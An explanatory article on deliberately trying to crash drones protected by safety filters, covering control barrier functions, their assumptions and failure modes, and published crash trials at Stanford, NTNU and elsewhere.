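# Asking people to crash an autonomous drone: what such safety trials can and cannot show

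## What is being tested when a pilot is asked to crash an autonomous drone?

An autonomous drone is an uncrewed aircraft whose software can choose and carry out its own movements. Most small ones are quadrotors, which the software steers by changing the speed of each of the four propellers. In a crash trial, a pilot operates an autonomous drone, or a hand-flown one with protective software running, with the stated aim of making it fail. The pilot typically uses a remote control to steer at obstacles, while the software alters any command that it predicts will end in an impact. When the pilot cannot cause a crash, developers often report this as evidence that the drone is safe. The strength of that evidence depends on which parts of the drone were running during the attempt and which events the developers had decided to count as failures.

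The question matters more now that neural networks do jobs in autonomous drones that hand-written formulas used to do, because it is hard to find where a network will go wrong by inspecting its thousands of fitted numbers. On 14 October 2026, *Science Robotics* published a study of a drone that had beaten three former human world champions. The study was widely reported, including by Live Science in *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026), by the team that built the drone at Delft University of Technology, dates the race to a year and a half earlier, on 11 and 12 April 2025, in a hall in Abu Dhabi. TU Delft pointed out in its announcement that the competition's organisers had designed both the aircraft and the track, whereas the researchers had controlled both in an earlier defeat of human pilots.

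The Delft drone flew two laps through eleven gates with a single camera, and its fastest run took 16.56 seconds. It used a learned controller, whose behaviour came from training in simulation rather than from a designer's equations. The controller was a small neural network with three layers of 64 neurons. It took in the state estimate (the drone's own calculation of its position, speed and attitude) and sent commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. This direct control of the motors differs from the usual arrangement and matters a good deal for crash trials.

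### From sensors to motors

Engineers call the chain of hardware and software that keeps a drone in the air its control stack. In a typical quadrotor it runs like this:

1. Sensors take measurements. An inertial measurement unit (IMU) senses acceleration and rotation, and one or more cameras view the surroundings. The Delft drone's accelerometer gave 1,000 readings a second, its gyroscope 2,000 and its camera 90 images.
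2. An estimator combines these readings into the state estimate. PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, has separate estimators for attitude and position.
3. A planner, or a human pilot, picks the next movement and issues a nominal command, which is the command before any safety software changes it. It may be a speed, an acceleration, or a combination of thrust and rotation.
4. A safety filter, if the drone has one, checks the nominal command against the state estimate and whatever the drone has by way of a map. It passes safe commands through and alters those it predicts will lead to a failure. Many filters do this with a control barrier function, a formula whose value stays at or above zero as long as the drone is in a safe state.
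5. The low-level flight controller turns the resulting command into motor commands. To accelerate forwards, for instance, a quadrotor has to tilt, so the controller speeds up the rear motors relative to the front ones until the estimated tilt matches the required one.
6. The motors respond, the drone moves, and the sensors measure the result.

All of this may run on one small board. PX4 also documents a common layout with a second "companion" computer, and some research systems spread the work further. *A Control Barrier Function for Safe Navigation with Online Gaussian Splatting Maps* (Chen, Swann and colleagues, 2024) describes the Stanford trial discussed in a later section. In that trial, the state estimate and the flight controller ran on the drone, but the safety filter ran on a desktop computer. The pilot's commands went to the desktop, which sent corrected commands to the drone over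 Wi-Fi, so anyone trying to crash the drone was also testing the wireless link.

### Where a learned component can sit

A network can replace nearly any of these steps, and the planner is the most familiar case. In 2022 Swift, from the University of Zurich, became the first autonomous drone to beat champion-level pilots in head-to-head races. Its network produced a total thrust and a set of rotation rates, the same commands a human racing pilot gives with the sticks, and a lower-level controller worked out the motor speeds.

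A safety filter, or the information it relies on, can also be learned from data. Chen and colleagues derived their filter's formula by hand, but the formula uses a map of obstacles that software fits to camera images and depth measurements during flight. If the map is missing a table leg, the drone may hit it even though the formula is correct.

The Delft team's drone uses one network for both guidance and flight control, with no conventional controller between it and the motors. A different network handles part of the perception by picking out the racing gates in each image. Guido de Croon, a co-author, told Live Science that the control network "receives an estimated state as input" from this separate process, so even this design has a boundary between modules. Other teams at the same event kept more of the modules separate. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for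 Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes a rival entry with distinct modules for perception, estimation, planning and control. That entry reached 43.2 km/h in the main time trial, against roughly 100 km/h for the Delft drone. The two entries differed in many other ways, so the gap in speed doesn't measure the benefit of merging modules. Separate modules matter for a crash trial because they leave places where a person can step in.

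### The pilot takes the planner's place

A pilot who supplies the commands replaces the planner, so the trial tests only the parts below it: the safety filter, the flight controller, the motors, and the state estimate the software relies on. It cannot show whether the planner would choose a gap too narrow for the drone or fly it to the wrong building. This limit is easy to forget because people call the whole machine autonomous. In the flights that Chen and colleagues reported, a person chose every route and the software only refused some of them.

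It is reasonable to test the lower layers with a hostile pilot, but the results carry over to a planner only as far as the pilot's commands covered the ones the planner will send. If the filter stops every dangerous command, their source should not matter, and a hostile human is a harsher source than a sensible planner. Chen and colleagues designed their filter to work under either. But software can send commands that a hand cannot. The Delft network could take a motor command from zero to full in two milliseconds, which is faster than a pilot can move a thumb. A flaw that appears only under very fast reversals would therefore go undetected however many times people tried to crash the drone.

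Asking a pilot to crash the drone cannot test some learned controllers. The Delft network takes the state estimate as input and sends its output to the motors. It has no input for a pilot's stick commands, so a person can fly the drone by hand only if an ordinary flight controller replaces the network, and the trial would then not test the network. Swift has a milder form of the same problem. A pilot could take over from its network and issue the thrust and rotation rates instead, but this would test the controller underneath, with the learned part switched off. A crash trial can test a learned controller only if that controller sits below the pilot and its developers have trained it to follow commands from above.

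An attacker has to defeat a network like Delft's in some other way, such as by moving a gate or degrading the camera image. That is closer to red-teaming, in which people or programs look for failures by any means the exercise's rules allow.

### Four tests that a crash trial resembles

An ordinary flight test checks whether the aircraft does what its makers claim. For certain drones, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires in its *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022) that the applicant demonstrate performance, stability and control across the range of flight conditions in the manual, at 5% or more above the maximum weight, with no loss of control or loss of flight. The extra weight makes the test harder, but the flying stays within the manual. The FAA's *Certification for Advanced Operations Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* describes the wider process as giving basic assurance that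 the aircraft "will operate as intended". In a crash trial, the pilot deliberately misuses the aircraft. A drone can pass either test and fail the other. It may fly every planned manoeuvre perfectly but have a filter that fails when someone dives at a wall, or it may have an excellent filter and a motor that wears out after forty hours.

Usability studies, like some crash trials, put ordinary people at the controls, but their participants are trying to succeed. If they crash, the interface or the instructions may be at fault. When the goal is to crash, a pilot who finds the sticks too confusing to make a fast, well-aimed run at an obstacle makes the drone look safer than it is.

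Races between humans and machines attract the most attention, but they are weak evidence about safety. The human flies a different drone and has no access to the machine's controls. Teams also know the track beforehand. Live Science reported that the Delft drone flew without a preloaded map of the course, but Bahnam and colleagues describe a flight plan with the positions of the gates, and MRS, one of the competing teams, writes in *Autonomous Racing League 2025 (A2RL)* that teams had track maps in advance.

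Above all, a racing team can accept crashes in exchange for speed, and the Delft team did. It trained several networks and found that the faster ones were less robust. The most reliable completed 88.4% of its 43 flights, while the one that won the time trial completed five of seven. The team flew that same time-trial network against the human pilots in the quarter-final, then switched to its fastest one for the semi-final and final. The official results list the Delft drone's times as 17.18 seconds in the quarter-final and 16.59 in the semi-final, with a cross instead of a time for its human opponents. In the final, both sides have a cross. Bahnam and colleagues count that as the third champion beaten. The result is fair as sport but is of little use to a safety engineer. The organisers' press release, ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), describes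 a crash at the next championship, in January 2026. A drone from another team, TII Racing, was level at four wins each with the world champion MinChan Kim when it struck a gate in the deciding race and could not recover.

In some demonstrations, somebody shoves a hovering drone or throws a ball at it, which tests something different from a crash trial. A shove acts on the airframe directly and never passes through the safety filter as a command, so it mostly tests whether the flight controller and motors can restore the drone's balance. A thrown ball tests whether the drone can detect a moving object in time. Chen and colleagues name moving objects as a case in which their map may be wrong, so a drone could prevent a determined pilot from crashing it in a room full of stationary obstacles, yet fail to avoid a ball.

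### What counts as a failure

"Crash" is too vague a word for scoring a trial, because developers can mean at least four different events by it. The differences are easiest to see using d, the distance from the drone's body to the nearest obstacle, and m, a safety margin that the developers choose beforehand, say 20 centimetres.

- Collision: d reaches zero at some moment in the flight.
- Crossing a safety margin without contact: d falls below m but stays above zero.
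- Leaving a permitted volume: the drone passes outside a region fixed in advance, whether or not there is anything out there to hit.
- Loss of control: the drone stops following its commands, for instance by tumbling, and does not recover within a stated time.

When a safety filter is running, "its commands" in the definition of loss of control has to mean the commands that leave the filter. The filter is designed to override the pilot occasionally, so if the phrase meant the pilot's nominal commands, every successful rescue would look like a loss of control.

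A drone must cross the margin before it collides, so scoring a trial by margin always counts at least as many failed flights as scoring the same trial by contact. The other definitions overlap only partly. A drone can tumble without hitting anything, or drift into a wall with every motor following the controller's commands.

The same trial can look successful if only collisions count as failures, and poor if crossing the safety filter's limit also counts. Chen and colleagues reported no collision and no loss of control, but in two of their three test environments the drone briefly went past the limit that the filter was meant to enforce, by 1 to 4 millimetres. An overshoot this small may not matter in practice, but it does matter to a claim that the filter keeps the drone inside its limit at all times. The researchers attributed the overshoot to the low-level controller not following the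 filter's output exactly.

Regulators have had the same problem with terminology. When the FAA consulted on its criteria, one member of the public asked how "loss of flight" differed from "loss of control", and whether it covered a drone that could no longer follow its flight plan but could still land safely (FAA, 2022). The designers of a crash trial have to settle the same point, because a filter that forces an emergency landing each time the pilot misbehaves prevents a collision but also ends the flight.

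The failure count also depends on which causes are included. Delft's most reliable network had a success rate of 88.4%, or five failures in 43 flights, and the team attributed most of those failures to development work or hardware. Excluding them is defensible when judging the network, but not when judging whether the drone will come down on somebody.

If d comes from the drone's own state estimate, an error in the estimate can hide the failure it causes. Bahnam and colleagues describe a crash in which the accelerometer hit the top of its range during a steep dive between two gates. The position calculated from its readings drifted away from the true one, and the drone flew into the lower gate. The data showed the drone heading for the gate only after the team recalculated its path, using a model of the drone's dynamics in place of the faulty readings. A margin computed on board would have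 been wrong as the drone approached the gate, which is a good reason to score a trial with an outside camera or a motion-capture system.

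## How can software refuse a command that would cause a crash?

A moving drone can't stop instantly, so a safety filter has to act well before the drone reaches an obstacle. How early depends on the drone's speed and how hard it can brake. Control barrier functions (CBFs) give the filter a rule for when to act. The theory guarantees that, under certain conditions, no pilot command can drive the drone out of the safe set. A real drone can violate any of these conditions, so if a pilot manages to crash it, either the software has a bug or one of the conditions didn't hold.

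### The safe set

The state x is a list of numbers describing the drone at one moment: its position, velocity, tilt and rate of rotation. A CBF is a function h that turns this list into a single number. The safe set consists of all the states for which

h(x) ≥ 0

The designer has to choose h so that the safe set leaves out states from which no command can prevent a crash. If h were only the distance to the nearest obstacle, a drone one metre from a wall and flying at it at 10 m/s would count as safe, although no command could save it.

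Take a drone flying straight at a wall at speed v, with brakes that can slow it by at most a. Stopping takes a distance of v²/(2a), so a better choice is

h = d − v²/(2a)

which is the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop. Suppose the drone can brake at 5 m/s². At 5 m/s it needs 2.5 m to stop. Ten metres from the wall, h is 7.5 m. At 2.5 m from the wall, h is zero, and the drone stays safe only if it is already braking as hard as it can.

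### How fast the margin may shrink

To keep h from becoming negative, the filter limits how fast it can fall. The CBF condition is

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a continuous, increasing function that equals zero when h does. A common choice is α(h) = γh, where γ is a positive constant. The condition then lets h fall quickly when it is large, more slowly as it shrinks, and not at all at zero. A drone that starts inside the safe set and obeys the condition at every instant never leaves. After t seconds, h is still at least e^(−γt) times its starting value, and this lower bound approaches zero but never drops below it.

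For the drone and the wall, this becomes a limit on the pilot's stick. Let u be the acceleration towards the wall, with negative values for braking. Differentiating h gives dh/dt = −v(1 + u/a), so the condition permits only

u ≤ a(γh/v − 1)

With γ set to 1 per second, a drone flying toward a wall at 5 m/s may still accelerate at up to 2.5 m/s² when the wall is 10 m away. At the same speed but 7.5 m away, it may hold its speed but not increase it. At 5 m it must brake at 2.5 m/s², and at 2.5 m it must brake at the full 5 m/s². Doubling γ lets the pilot hold 5 m/s until the wall is 5 m away, but the drone must then brake harder later. Designers tune γ (or α in general) to balance the pilot's freedom against the braking power held in reserve.

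### The closest permitted command

The condition usually permits many commands, and the filter picks the one closest to what the pilot asked for. Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, give the standard form of this calculation. With u_nom for the nominal command, it reads:

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² over all u in U,

subject to (∂h/∂x)(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

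- u is a candidate command. The one that solves the problem, written u*, goes to the flight controller.
- ‖u − u_nom‖² is the squared size of the change to the nominal command.
- U is the set of commands the drone can physically carry out, for example thrusts between zero and the motors' maximum.
- f(x) describes how the state changes by itself, through gravity and the motion the drone already has. g(x) describes how a command changes it. Together they are the filter's model of the drone's dynamics.
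- ∂h/∂x describes how h responds to a small change in each part of the state, so the whole left-hand side of the constraint is dh/dt written out.
- α(h(x)) is the same function as before.

Engineers call this kind of problem a quadratic program (QP). If the pilot's command already meets the constraint, the solution is that same command, and the pilot notices nothing. If the example drone is 5 m from the wall and moving toward it at 5 m/s, and the pilot pushes the stick forward to request an acceleration of 3 m/s², the filter sends −2.5 m/s² instead and the drone brakes.

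The filter overrides less of the pilot's command when the drone has room to move sideways. Rahmadiansah (2026), in *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits*, works out the correction for a single round obstacle when nothing else restricts the drone. The filter adds the smallest acceleration directly away from the obstacle's centre that satisfies the constraint, and it doesn't change the part of the command that directs the drone past the obstacle.

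If h depends only on position, the constraint cannot restrict the command u, because u has no immediate effect on position and so does not appear in dh/dt. Rahmadiansah commands acceleration, which changes velocity and then position, and so has to differentiate h twice before u appears. *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a filter that commands thrust and torque. Torque is four steps away from position, because it changes the rate of rotation, which changes the tilt, then the velocity, then the position. Even so, a computer on board the drone solved the resulting problem 250 times a second.

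### Simulating an emergency stop

Finding a valid h for a real quadrotor is much harder than for a point moving at a wall. The function has to allow for tilt, rotation and the limits of the motors, and the methods that compute it exactly become impractical as the number of variables grows. Singletary and colleagues described their racing drone with thirteen. Instead of looking for a formula, they had the drone's software rehearse an escape at every update, using a backup controller whose only job is to stop the drone and make it hover:

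1. The software starts from the current state estimate and simulates what would happen over the next T seconds if the backup controller took over now.
2. It computes h at each point along the simulated path. In their flights, h was positive inside a large box of air and negative outside it. At the end of the path the software also checks that the drone would have slowed to 0.1 m/s or less.
3. It keeps the smallest of all these values and calls it h_I. If h_I is zero or more, the drone has a way out from where it is.
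4. It blends the pilot's command with the backup controller's command according to the size of h_I.

The blend is a weighted average:

u = λ·u_nom + (1 − λ)·u_backup, with λ = 1 − e^(−βh_I/v)

In this formula, v is the speed towards the boundary, and β is a constant that sets how late the backup controller comes in. If h_I is negative, the software replaces it with zero. When βh_I/v equals 3, the pilot's command has a weight of 95%. At 0.7 the two commands have about equal weight, and at zero the backup controller has full control. Dividing by v makes the filter step in earlier when the drone approaches the boundary quickly, without holding it back when it approaches slowly.

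The safety argument is that the drone must pass through h_I = 0 before it can leave the set of states with an escape route, and at that point it is flying the escape that the software has just simulated. The designers also made the backup controller steer the drone slightly back from the boundary, because if it only stopped the drone there, λ would stay near zero and the pilot would be stuck.

The method avoids calculating how h_I responds to every part of the state, which Singletary and colleagues say normally takes a desktop-class processor. Their version ran in about 350 microseconds on a 10-gram microcontroller, 400 times a second, in flights at over 100 km/h. However, blending gives the pilot less freedom near the boundary, because it weakens the whole command, including the harmless part. A QP filter can let a drone fly quickly alongside a wall, because it only needs to correct the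 part of the command directed towards the wall.

The choice of backup manoeuvre determines how much airspace the filter lets the drone use. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) compares three versions of the method in a simulated landing between narrow walls. All three kept the quadrotor safe within strict limits on its commands, but they differed in how large a region they could certify as safe, and so in how far the drone could descend. An overly conservative backup manoeuvre makes a drone hard to crash but also hard to use, and a count of crashes does not measure the loss of usefulness. Some aircraft also cannot stop in mid-air as a backup. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) fitted a filter of this kind to a modified F-16 fighter, which cannot hover, and used a level 180-degree turn instead.

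### A flaw that only a fast pilot finds

Suppose the filter on the example drone waits until the last possible moment and then brakes at the full 5 m/s². Its designers have added a safety margin of 0.3 m to the stopping distance, so at 5 m/s the drone starts to brake 2.8 m from the wall. But they have overlooked a 0.1 s delay, perhaps from a radio link, between the filter's braking command and the motors' response. The drone keeps flying at 5 m/s during that delay.

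| Speed | Stopping distance | Distance flown during the delay | Filter brakes at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 0.4 m | 0.2 m | 0.7 m | stops 0.1 m short of the wall |
| 3 m/s | 0.9 m | 0.3 m | 1.2 m | stops just as it reaches the wall |
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 0.5 m | 2.8 m | hits the wall at 1.4 m/s |
| 8 m/s | 6.4 m | 0.8 m | 6.7 m | hits the wall at 2.2 m/s |

The margin covers the delay at speeds up to 3 m/s but not above. A cautious pilot who flies at the wall a hundred times at 2 m/s will stop safely every time and learn no more about the delay than on the first flight, whereas a single flight at 5 m/s exposes the flaw. A gentler filter would hide the flaw for longer. With γ = 1, the filter described earlier begins to slow a 5 m/s drone 7.5 m from the wall, leaving braking power in reserve to make up for some delay.

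*Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (Kiss, Daş and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying error to the filter checking the condition for the drone's current state, although the command will act on its state a moment later. The paper proposes predicting that later state from the commands sent but not yet carried out, and checking the condition there. In the example, the software would first subtract 0.5 m from the distance.

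The prediction is accurate only if the designers' estimate of the delay is accurate. If they allow for 0.1 s and the true delay is 0.15 s, a drone moving at 5 m/s flies 0.25 m farther than predicted, which is within the 0.3 m margin. At 8 m/s the error is 0.4 m, and the drone hits the wall. Kiss and colleagues add a correction for such errors that is strongest near the edge of the safe set. The correction requires a known upper bound on the error, and they demonstrated it in a simulation of a car's cruise control, not on a drone.

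A quadrotor has a further source of lateness that has nothing to do with electronics. It has to tilt to slow down, just as it does to speed up, and tilting takes time. Shi, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Escape-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Quadrotor Safety under Body-Rate Limits*, calculate what this does to the formula h = d − v²/(2a), which treats full braking as available at once. If the thrust points partly towards the obstacle, the drone has to rotate until the thrust no longer does so before it can slow down at all. At an approach speed v and a maximum turning rate ω, the drone covers at least

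v(φ − π/2)/ω

in the meantime, where φ is the angle in radians between the thrust and the direction of escape. The drone they modelled could turn at 3.05 radians a second, or about 175 degrees. In the worst case, with the thrust pointing straight at the obstacle, the formula wrongly counts a band 2.6 m wide as safe at 5 m/s. That band is as long as the whole stopping distance in the wall example.

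Pilots rarely fly with the drone lying on its side, but they can easily produce a milder case. A drone leaning 30 degrees forward as it accelerates toward a wall has φ = 120 degrees, and the same formula gives 0.86 m. This is a lower limit because the formula ignores the lag before the drone starts to rotate and the speed it gains while the thrust still drives it forward. A pilot therefore tests the filter harder by holding the stick forward until it intervenes than by building up the same speed and then coasting.

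In simulated flights with a detailed quadrotor model, Shi and colleagues found that a controller using the simple stopping-distance formula failed in 15% and 25% of episodes in the two scenarios that entered this band. Their own controller, which accounts for the current direction of thrust, completed every scenario they tried. A large enough constant margin would cover the gap on a drone with a fixed top speed, although they argue that no constant margin can, because the gap grows with speed. For their drone, limited to 5 m/s, that margin would mean staying 2.6 m away from everything, even when hovering. The backup method can avoid the problem because its simulation includes the drone's rotation, provided the simulated drone turns no faster than the real one.

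### What the guarantee assumes

The mathematics shows that the drone in the equations stays in its safe set. For the real drone to do the same, six things have to hold:

- The model of the dynamics is accurate: the drone responds to commands as f and g predict.
- The state estimate is accurate, or its error has a known limit that the filter allows for.
- The map is accurate, with every obstacle in it and in the right place.
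- The drone has enough braking power to carry out the commands that the condition requires.
- Delays and disturbances such as wind stay within bounds that the designers have allowed for.
- The flight starts inside the safe set.

The last is the easiest to overlook. Rahmadiansah's proof requires the drone to start outside every obstacle's safety zone, without approaching any of them too fast. If someone switches the filter on halfway through a dive, the proof does not cover the rest of the flight.

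In the F-16 tests, the software relied on an inaccurate model. It set a limit of 4 on the load factor, the force in g that the pilot feels, and the test pilot tried to exceed it by pulling hard on the stick. The filter's commands stayed within the limit, but the measured load exceeded it by fractions of a g. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues attribute this to their simplified model of the aircraft's actuators, which did not include overshoot. They point out that the assurances depend on the model chosen for the design.

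An error in the state estimate can have worse results. *Safe and Robust Observer-Controller Synthesis using Control Barrier Functions* (2022) describes flights by a Crazyflie, a palm-sized research quadrotor, along a figure of eight that ran through a physical barrier. With a baseline filter, the drone slowed down as it approached, so the filter would have looked as if it was working until the drone hit the barrier. The drone stayed clear when it used a filter designed for errors in the estimate.

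Laboratories often supply several of these conditions themselves. In the three real flights in *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions*, a motion-capture system measured the drone's state 240 times a second, and the researchers gave the filter the position and radius of all nine obstacles. The drone steered round them. These flights are good evidence that the calculation runs fast enough and works on real motors, but little evidence of how a drone would perform if it had to find its own position and the obstacles by camera. In *"Provably Safe" in the Wild*, which tested such a drone outdoors, 4 of 16 flights failed to maintain safety.

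The proof also treats time as continuous, whereas a computer holds each command until the next update. Between updates, h can fall faster than the condition allows. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026), a simulation study of a learned barrier, reports that 5 of 576 quadrotor runs ended in collisions, with at most 6.6 cm of overlap, when the filter used only the barrier and the QP. Adding a check on the state at the end of each time step, with braking as a fallback, prevented all five collisions.

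Public accounts of safety filters tend to leave out such conditions. In 2026 the University of Houston announced a "safety supervisor" for quadrotors, developed by the engineer Marzia Cescon. Fickman's article for the university, *New Autonomous Monitor Prevents Drone Crashes in Real Time*, describes it as an onboard module that monitors the drone's tilt and position. Cescon compares it to an "invisible fence". When the software predicts that the drone will come dangerously close to the fence, it pushes the drone away. The supervisor is a CBF used for run-time assurance, in which a separate monitor overrides the main controller only when a safety limit is at risk.

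The team's test resembled a crash trial in which a computer, rather than a person, gave the commands. According to DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, the researchers gave the drone reference paths that deliberately led out of the safe zone, and the supervisor corrected each one in time. The laboratory rig allowed movement in only a couple of axes. DroneXL is sceptical of the university's emphasis on preventing crashes, since ordinary drones already recover from gusts, and considers the mathematical proof the real advance. But it overstates the proof when it describes the drone as backed by mathematics "proven to catch it every time". The proof does not cover gusts stronger than the designers allowed for, and neither article mentions how strong a gust the supervisor can handle.

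### When no permitted command exists

The QP has no solution when the condition demands more braking than the drone can produce, because no command in U then meets the constraint. Rahmadiansah tested how the limit on acceleration affects this in a simulation of a quadrotor following a path through three round obstacles. The path ran straight through the obstacles' safety zones, so the tracking controller commanded the drone to enter them, as a hostile pilot might. Each zone extended 0.45 m beyond the point where drone and obstacle would touch.

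When the drone could accelerate at 0.75 m/s² or more in each direction, the filter always found a solution and kept the drone out of the zones, though only by about a millimetre. With a limit of 0.5 m/s², the filter found no solution at 352 of the roughly 2,200 recorded instants, and the drone went 1.415 m into a zone, almost a metre past the point of contact. With no filter and a higher acceleration limit, the drone had gone in 1.421 m, so the filter made almost no difference here.

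The reason is the fallback, the command the software sends to the motors when the QP has no answer. In this simulation, it was the nominal command, trimmed to the acceleration limit, so the filter passed on the dangerous command when the drone most needed protection. Rahmadiansah states that the guarantee does not cover those moments. Braking as hard as possible would be a more natural choice for a real drone, though it could not guarantee a safe stop either. The simulation also made the filter's job easier than it would be in a real flight, because the simulated drone was a point with perfect sensors, no delay and no need to tilt.

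Two obstacles can leave the drone with no command that satisfies both safety constraints, even if it could satisfy either one alone. This may happen when one constraint requires the drone to accelerate left and the other requires it to accelerate right. Kiss and colleagues describe the same conflict between a safety condition and a limit on the command itself, and derive a test for whether the two are compatible. For a pilot trying to cause a crash, a fast run into a narrowing gap is therefore more promising than another run at a flat wall.

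The software can detect when no command is permitted, but that warning comes too late if the designers have overestimated the braking power. Suppose the example drone carries a heavy load and can brake at only 3 m/s² instead of 5. It then needs 4.2 m to stop from 5 m/s, but the filter still calculates 2.5 m. At that speed, the QP still finds a permitted command when the drone is between 4.2 m and 2.5 m from the wall, even though the drone can no longer stop in time.

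The backup method avoids the first of these problems by construction. As long as h_I is zero or more, the backup command is within the motors' limits and leads to a safe hover in the simulation, so at least one acceptable command always exists. The method does not protect against the second problem, because a simulation with the wrong braking power produces escape routes that the drone cannot fly. If a gust pushes the drone to a state from which the simulated escape fails, λ drops to zero and the backup controller takes over completely, but the proof no longer covers the flight.

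## What happened when pilots tried?

In at least three published experiments, a person deliberately tried to fly a drone with a safety filter into an obstacle, and the drone never collided. Chen and colleagues ran one, and a laboratory at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) ran the other two. In some similar tests, the pilot flew aggressively but without any reported instruction to crash. In others, a person attacked the drone with a sword.

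### The Stanford flights

Chen and colleagues, from Stanford and Imperial College London, make the boldest claim. They write in their abstract that with their filter, SAFER-Splat, "a human pilot cannot invoke a collision" when flying the drone by remote control.

The drone was a 22-centimetre quadrotor. It mapped its surroundings by Gaussian splatting, a technique that represents a scene as a cloud of soft-edged ellipsoids and adjusts them until pictures rendered from the cloud match the camera's images. The maps contained 150,000 to 300,000 ellipsoids. The pilot commanded accelerations, and the filter corrected them 15 times a second while the map was still growing. In three scenes, the pilot repeatedly flew the drone at obstacles, and it never hit one.

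Chen and colleagues do not report how many people flew, how many attempts they made or how fast the drone was going. They refer to "the operator", which suggests one person, but they do not say whether that person was an experienced pilot or had helped build the filter. Speed is the most serious omission. At 15 corrections a second, a drone flying at 0.5 m/s travels 3 cm between corrections, while one flying at 2 m/s travels 13 cm. If the operator flew slowly, the trial could have missed a flaw like the delay in the earlier wall example.

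The researchers switched the filter on 5 to 30 seconds after takeoff, when the drone had mapped some of the scene. The map matters because the filter calculates distances only to the ellipsoids in it and treats any space without them as free. A good strategy for a pilot trying to crash would therefore be to fly sideways or backwards into a corner that no camera had faced. Chen and colleagues do not report anyone trying this.

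The same map supplied the safety margin. For each ellipsoid, the barrier function is

h = D² − (r + ε)²

where D is the distance from the drone's centre to the nearest point of the ellipsoid, r is the radius of a sphere around the drone, and ε is an extra buffer. D depends on the drone's estimate of its own position and on its own map. If the map puts a wall 5 cm too far back, h can stay positive while the drone touches the wall. The researchers acknowledge a small gap between real and mapped surfaces, and they rely on the buffer to cover it, but they don't give the size of the buffer they used in flight. Their filter also measured distances to smaller ellipsoids than it might have done. They describe the surface enclosing 99% of each ellipsoid's spread as the minimum geometry of the scene, but used the surface at one standard deviation, which is about 3.4 times closer to the centre.

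The reported overshoot of 1 to 4 mm is therefore the difference between an estimated position and an estimated surface, and either estimate could be wrong by more than that. The researchers suspect that air turbulence from the rotors near obstacles made the drone harder to control. The scenes contained motion-capture cameras that might have measured the clearance independently, but the team reports no such measurement. The evidence that the drone did not collide is stronger, because an observer can see contact and the team published full recordings of the flights.

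#### What the proof assumes about braking

Chen and colleagues also prove that their filter can always find a permitted command. They do this by naming one that always qualifies:

u = −(α + β)v

Here v is the drone's velocity, and α and β are positive constants that determine how early the filter intervenes. The command tells the drone to brake in proportion to its speed. The main theorem sets no limit on acceleration, so it applies to a drone that can brake as hard as the formula requires, which no real quadrotor can do. In Rahmadiansah's simulations, a tight limit on acceleration left a filter with no permitted commands.

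A corollary extends the result to drones with a maximum acceleration a_max and a maximum speed v_max, provided that

α + β ≤ a_max / v_max

If the drone can brake at 5 m/s² and fly at up to 5 m/s, α + β can be at most 1 per second. A drone that brakes from top speed by this rule alone travels 5 m before it stops, twice as far as with full braking. Designers can choose larger constants to let the pilot fly closer to obstacles at speed, but the corollary then no longer guarantees that the drone can carry out the braking command. The team does not report the constants or the limits for the real flights, so readers cannot check whether the corollary covered those flights.

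The theorem also requires only that the drone's position be safe when the filter starts, which is not enough. For example, α and β could both be 1 per second, with h starting at 1 and falling at 10 per second. If the filter allows everything its constraint permits, h follows the curve (1 − 9t)e^(−t), which drops below zero after a ninth of a second. The drone satisfies the constraint throughout but still leaves the safe set, because it was approaching too fast at the start. The researchers switched the filter on in mid-flight, so the guarantee depended on how the operator was flying at that moment.

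The team's simulations are another reason to doubt the word "cannot". The researchers ran 100 flights in each of five virtual scenes, with a simple automatic controller in place of a pilot, and report that their method "can become unsafe due to dynamics noise, but infrequently". Later in the paper, they describe the real flights more modestly, as collision-free motion even when the operator tried to force a collision. The evidence supports that description, since an operator flying at unknown speeds failed to hit stationary obstacles in three scenes, after the drone had had time to start a map.

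### A hallway and a forest

The NTNU laboratory published both of its trials in 2025. In *Embedded Safe Reactive Navigation for Multirotors Systems using Control Barrier Functions*, Misyats, Harms and colleagues (2025) tested a filter that runs on the drone as part of the PX4 autopilot. It keeps no map and avoids only what a depth sensor has just measured within 5 m. An operator with a joystick tried to fly the drone into obstacles in a university hallway. The filter steered the drone over and around them and stopped it in front of a wall.

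The barrier value dropped below zero a few times during the flight. The researchers attribute this to obstacles that came into view suddenly, sensor noise, and the drone not following the corrected commands exactly. The value could be negative even when the drone kept the required 0.7 m from every measured point, because this barrier function also accounts for closing speed.

The researchers acknowledge a weakness that a hostile pilot could exploit. A drone without a map cannot be completely safe under arbitrary movements if its sensor covers less than 180 degrees, because it can drift into something just outside its view. They address this by keeping the direction of travel within the sensor's view, but only horizontally, because a vertical rule would have restricted the drone too much for many tasks. The rule is also a soft constraint, which the filter can break, with a penalty, when it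 has no better option. A steep climb or descent would be an obvious way to attack this design. The drone did pass over obstacles, but the researchers do not report whether the operator tried anything steeper.

*Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (Harms, Jacquet and Alexis, 2025) describes the other trial, in which an operator flew a drone in a forest in a slight wind. The drone was half a metre wide, weighed 2.58 kg and carried a laser scanner. It divided the space around it into 20-centimetre cubes, and its filter avoided the nearest 400 occupied cubes. The operator used horizontal and vertical commands to try to crash the drone into trees and the ground, but it hit neither.

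The drone always stayed at least 0.5 m from the centre of any occupied cube, the minimum allowed, so it passed the test on distance as well as on contact. But the combined barrier value, which the filter uses to choose commands, often fell below zero. Harms and colleagues attribute this to disturbances.

The 0.5 m limit also leaves less room than it seems to, because the filter measures it from the centre of the drone. With these dimensions, a corner of the drone extends 37 cm from its centre, and the cube extends at least 10 cm from its own. If a corner points at the cube, the gap between them is at most 3 cm.

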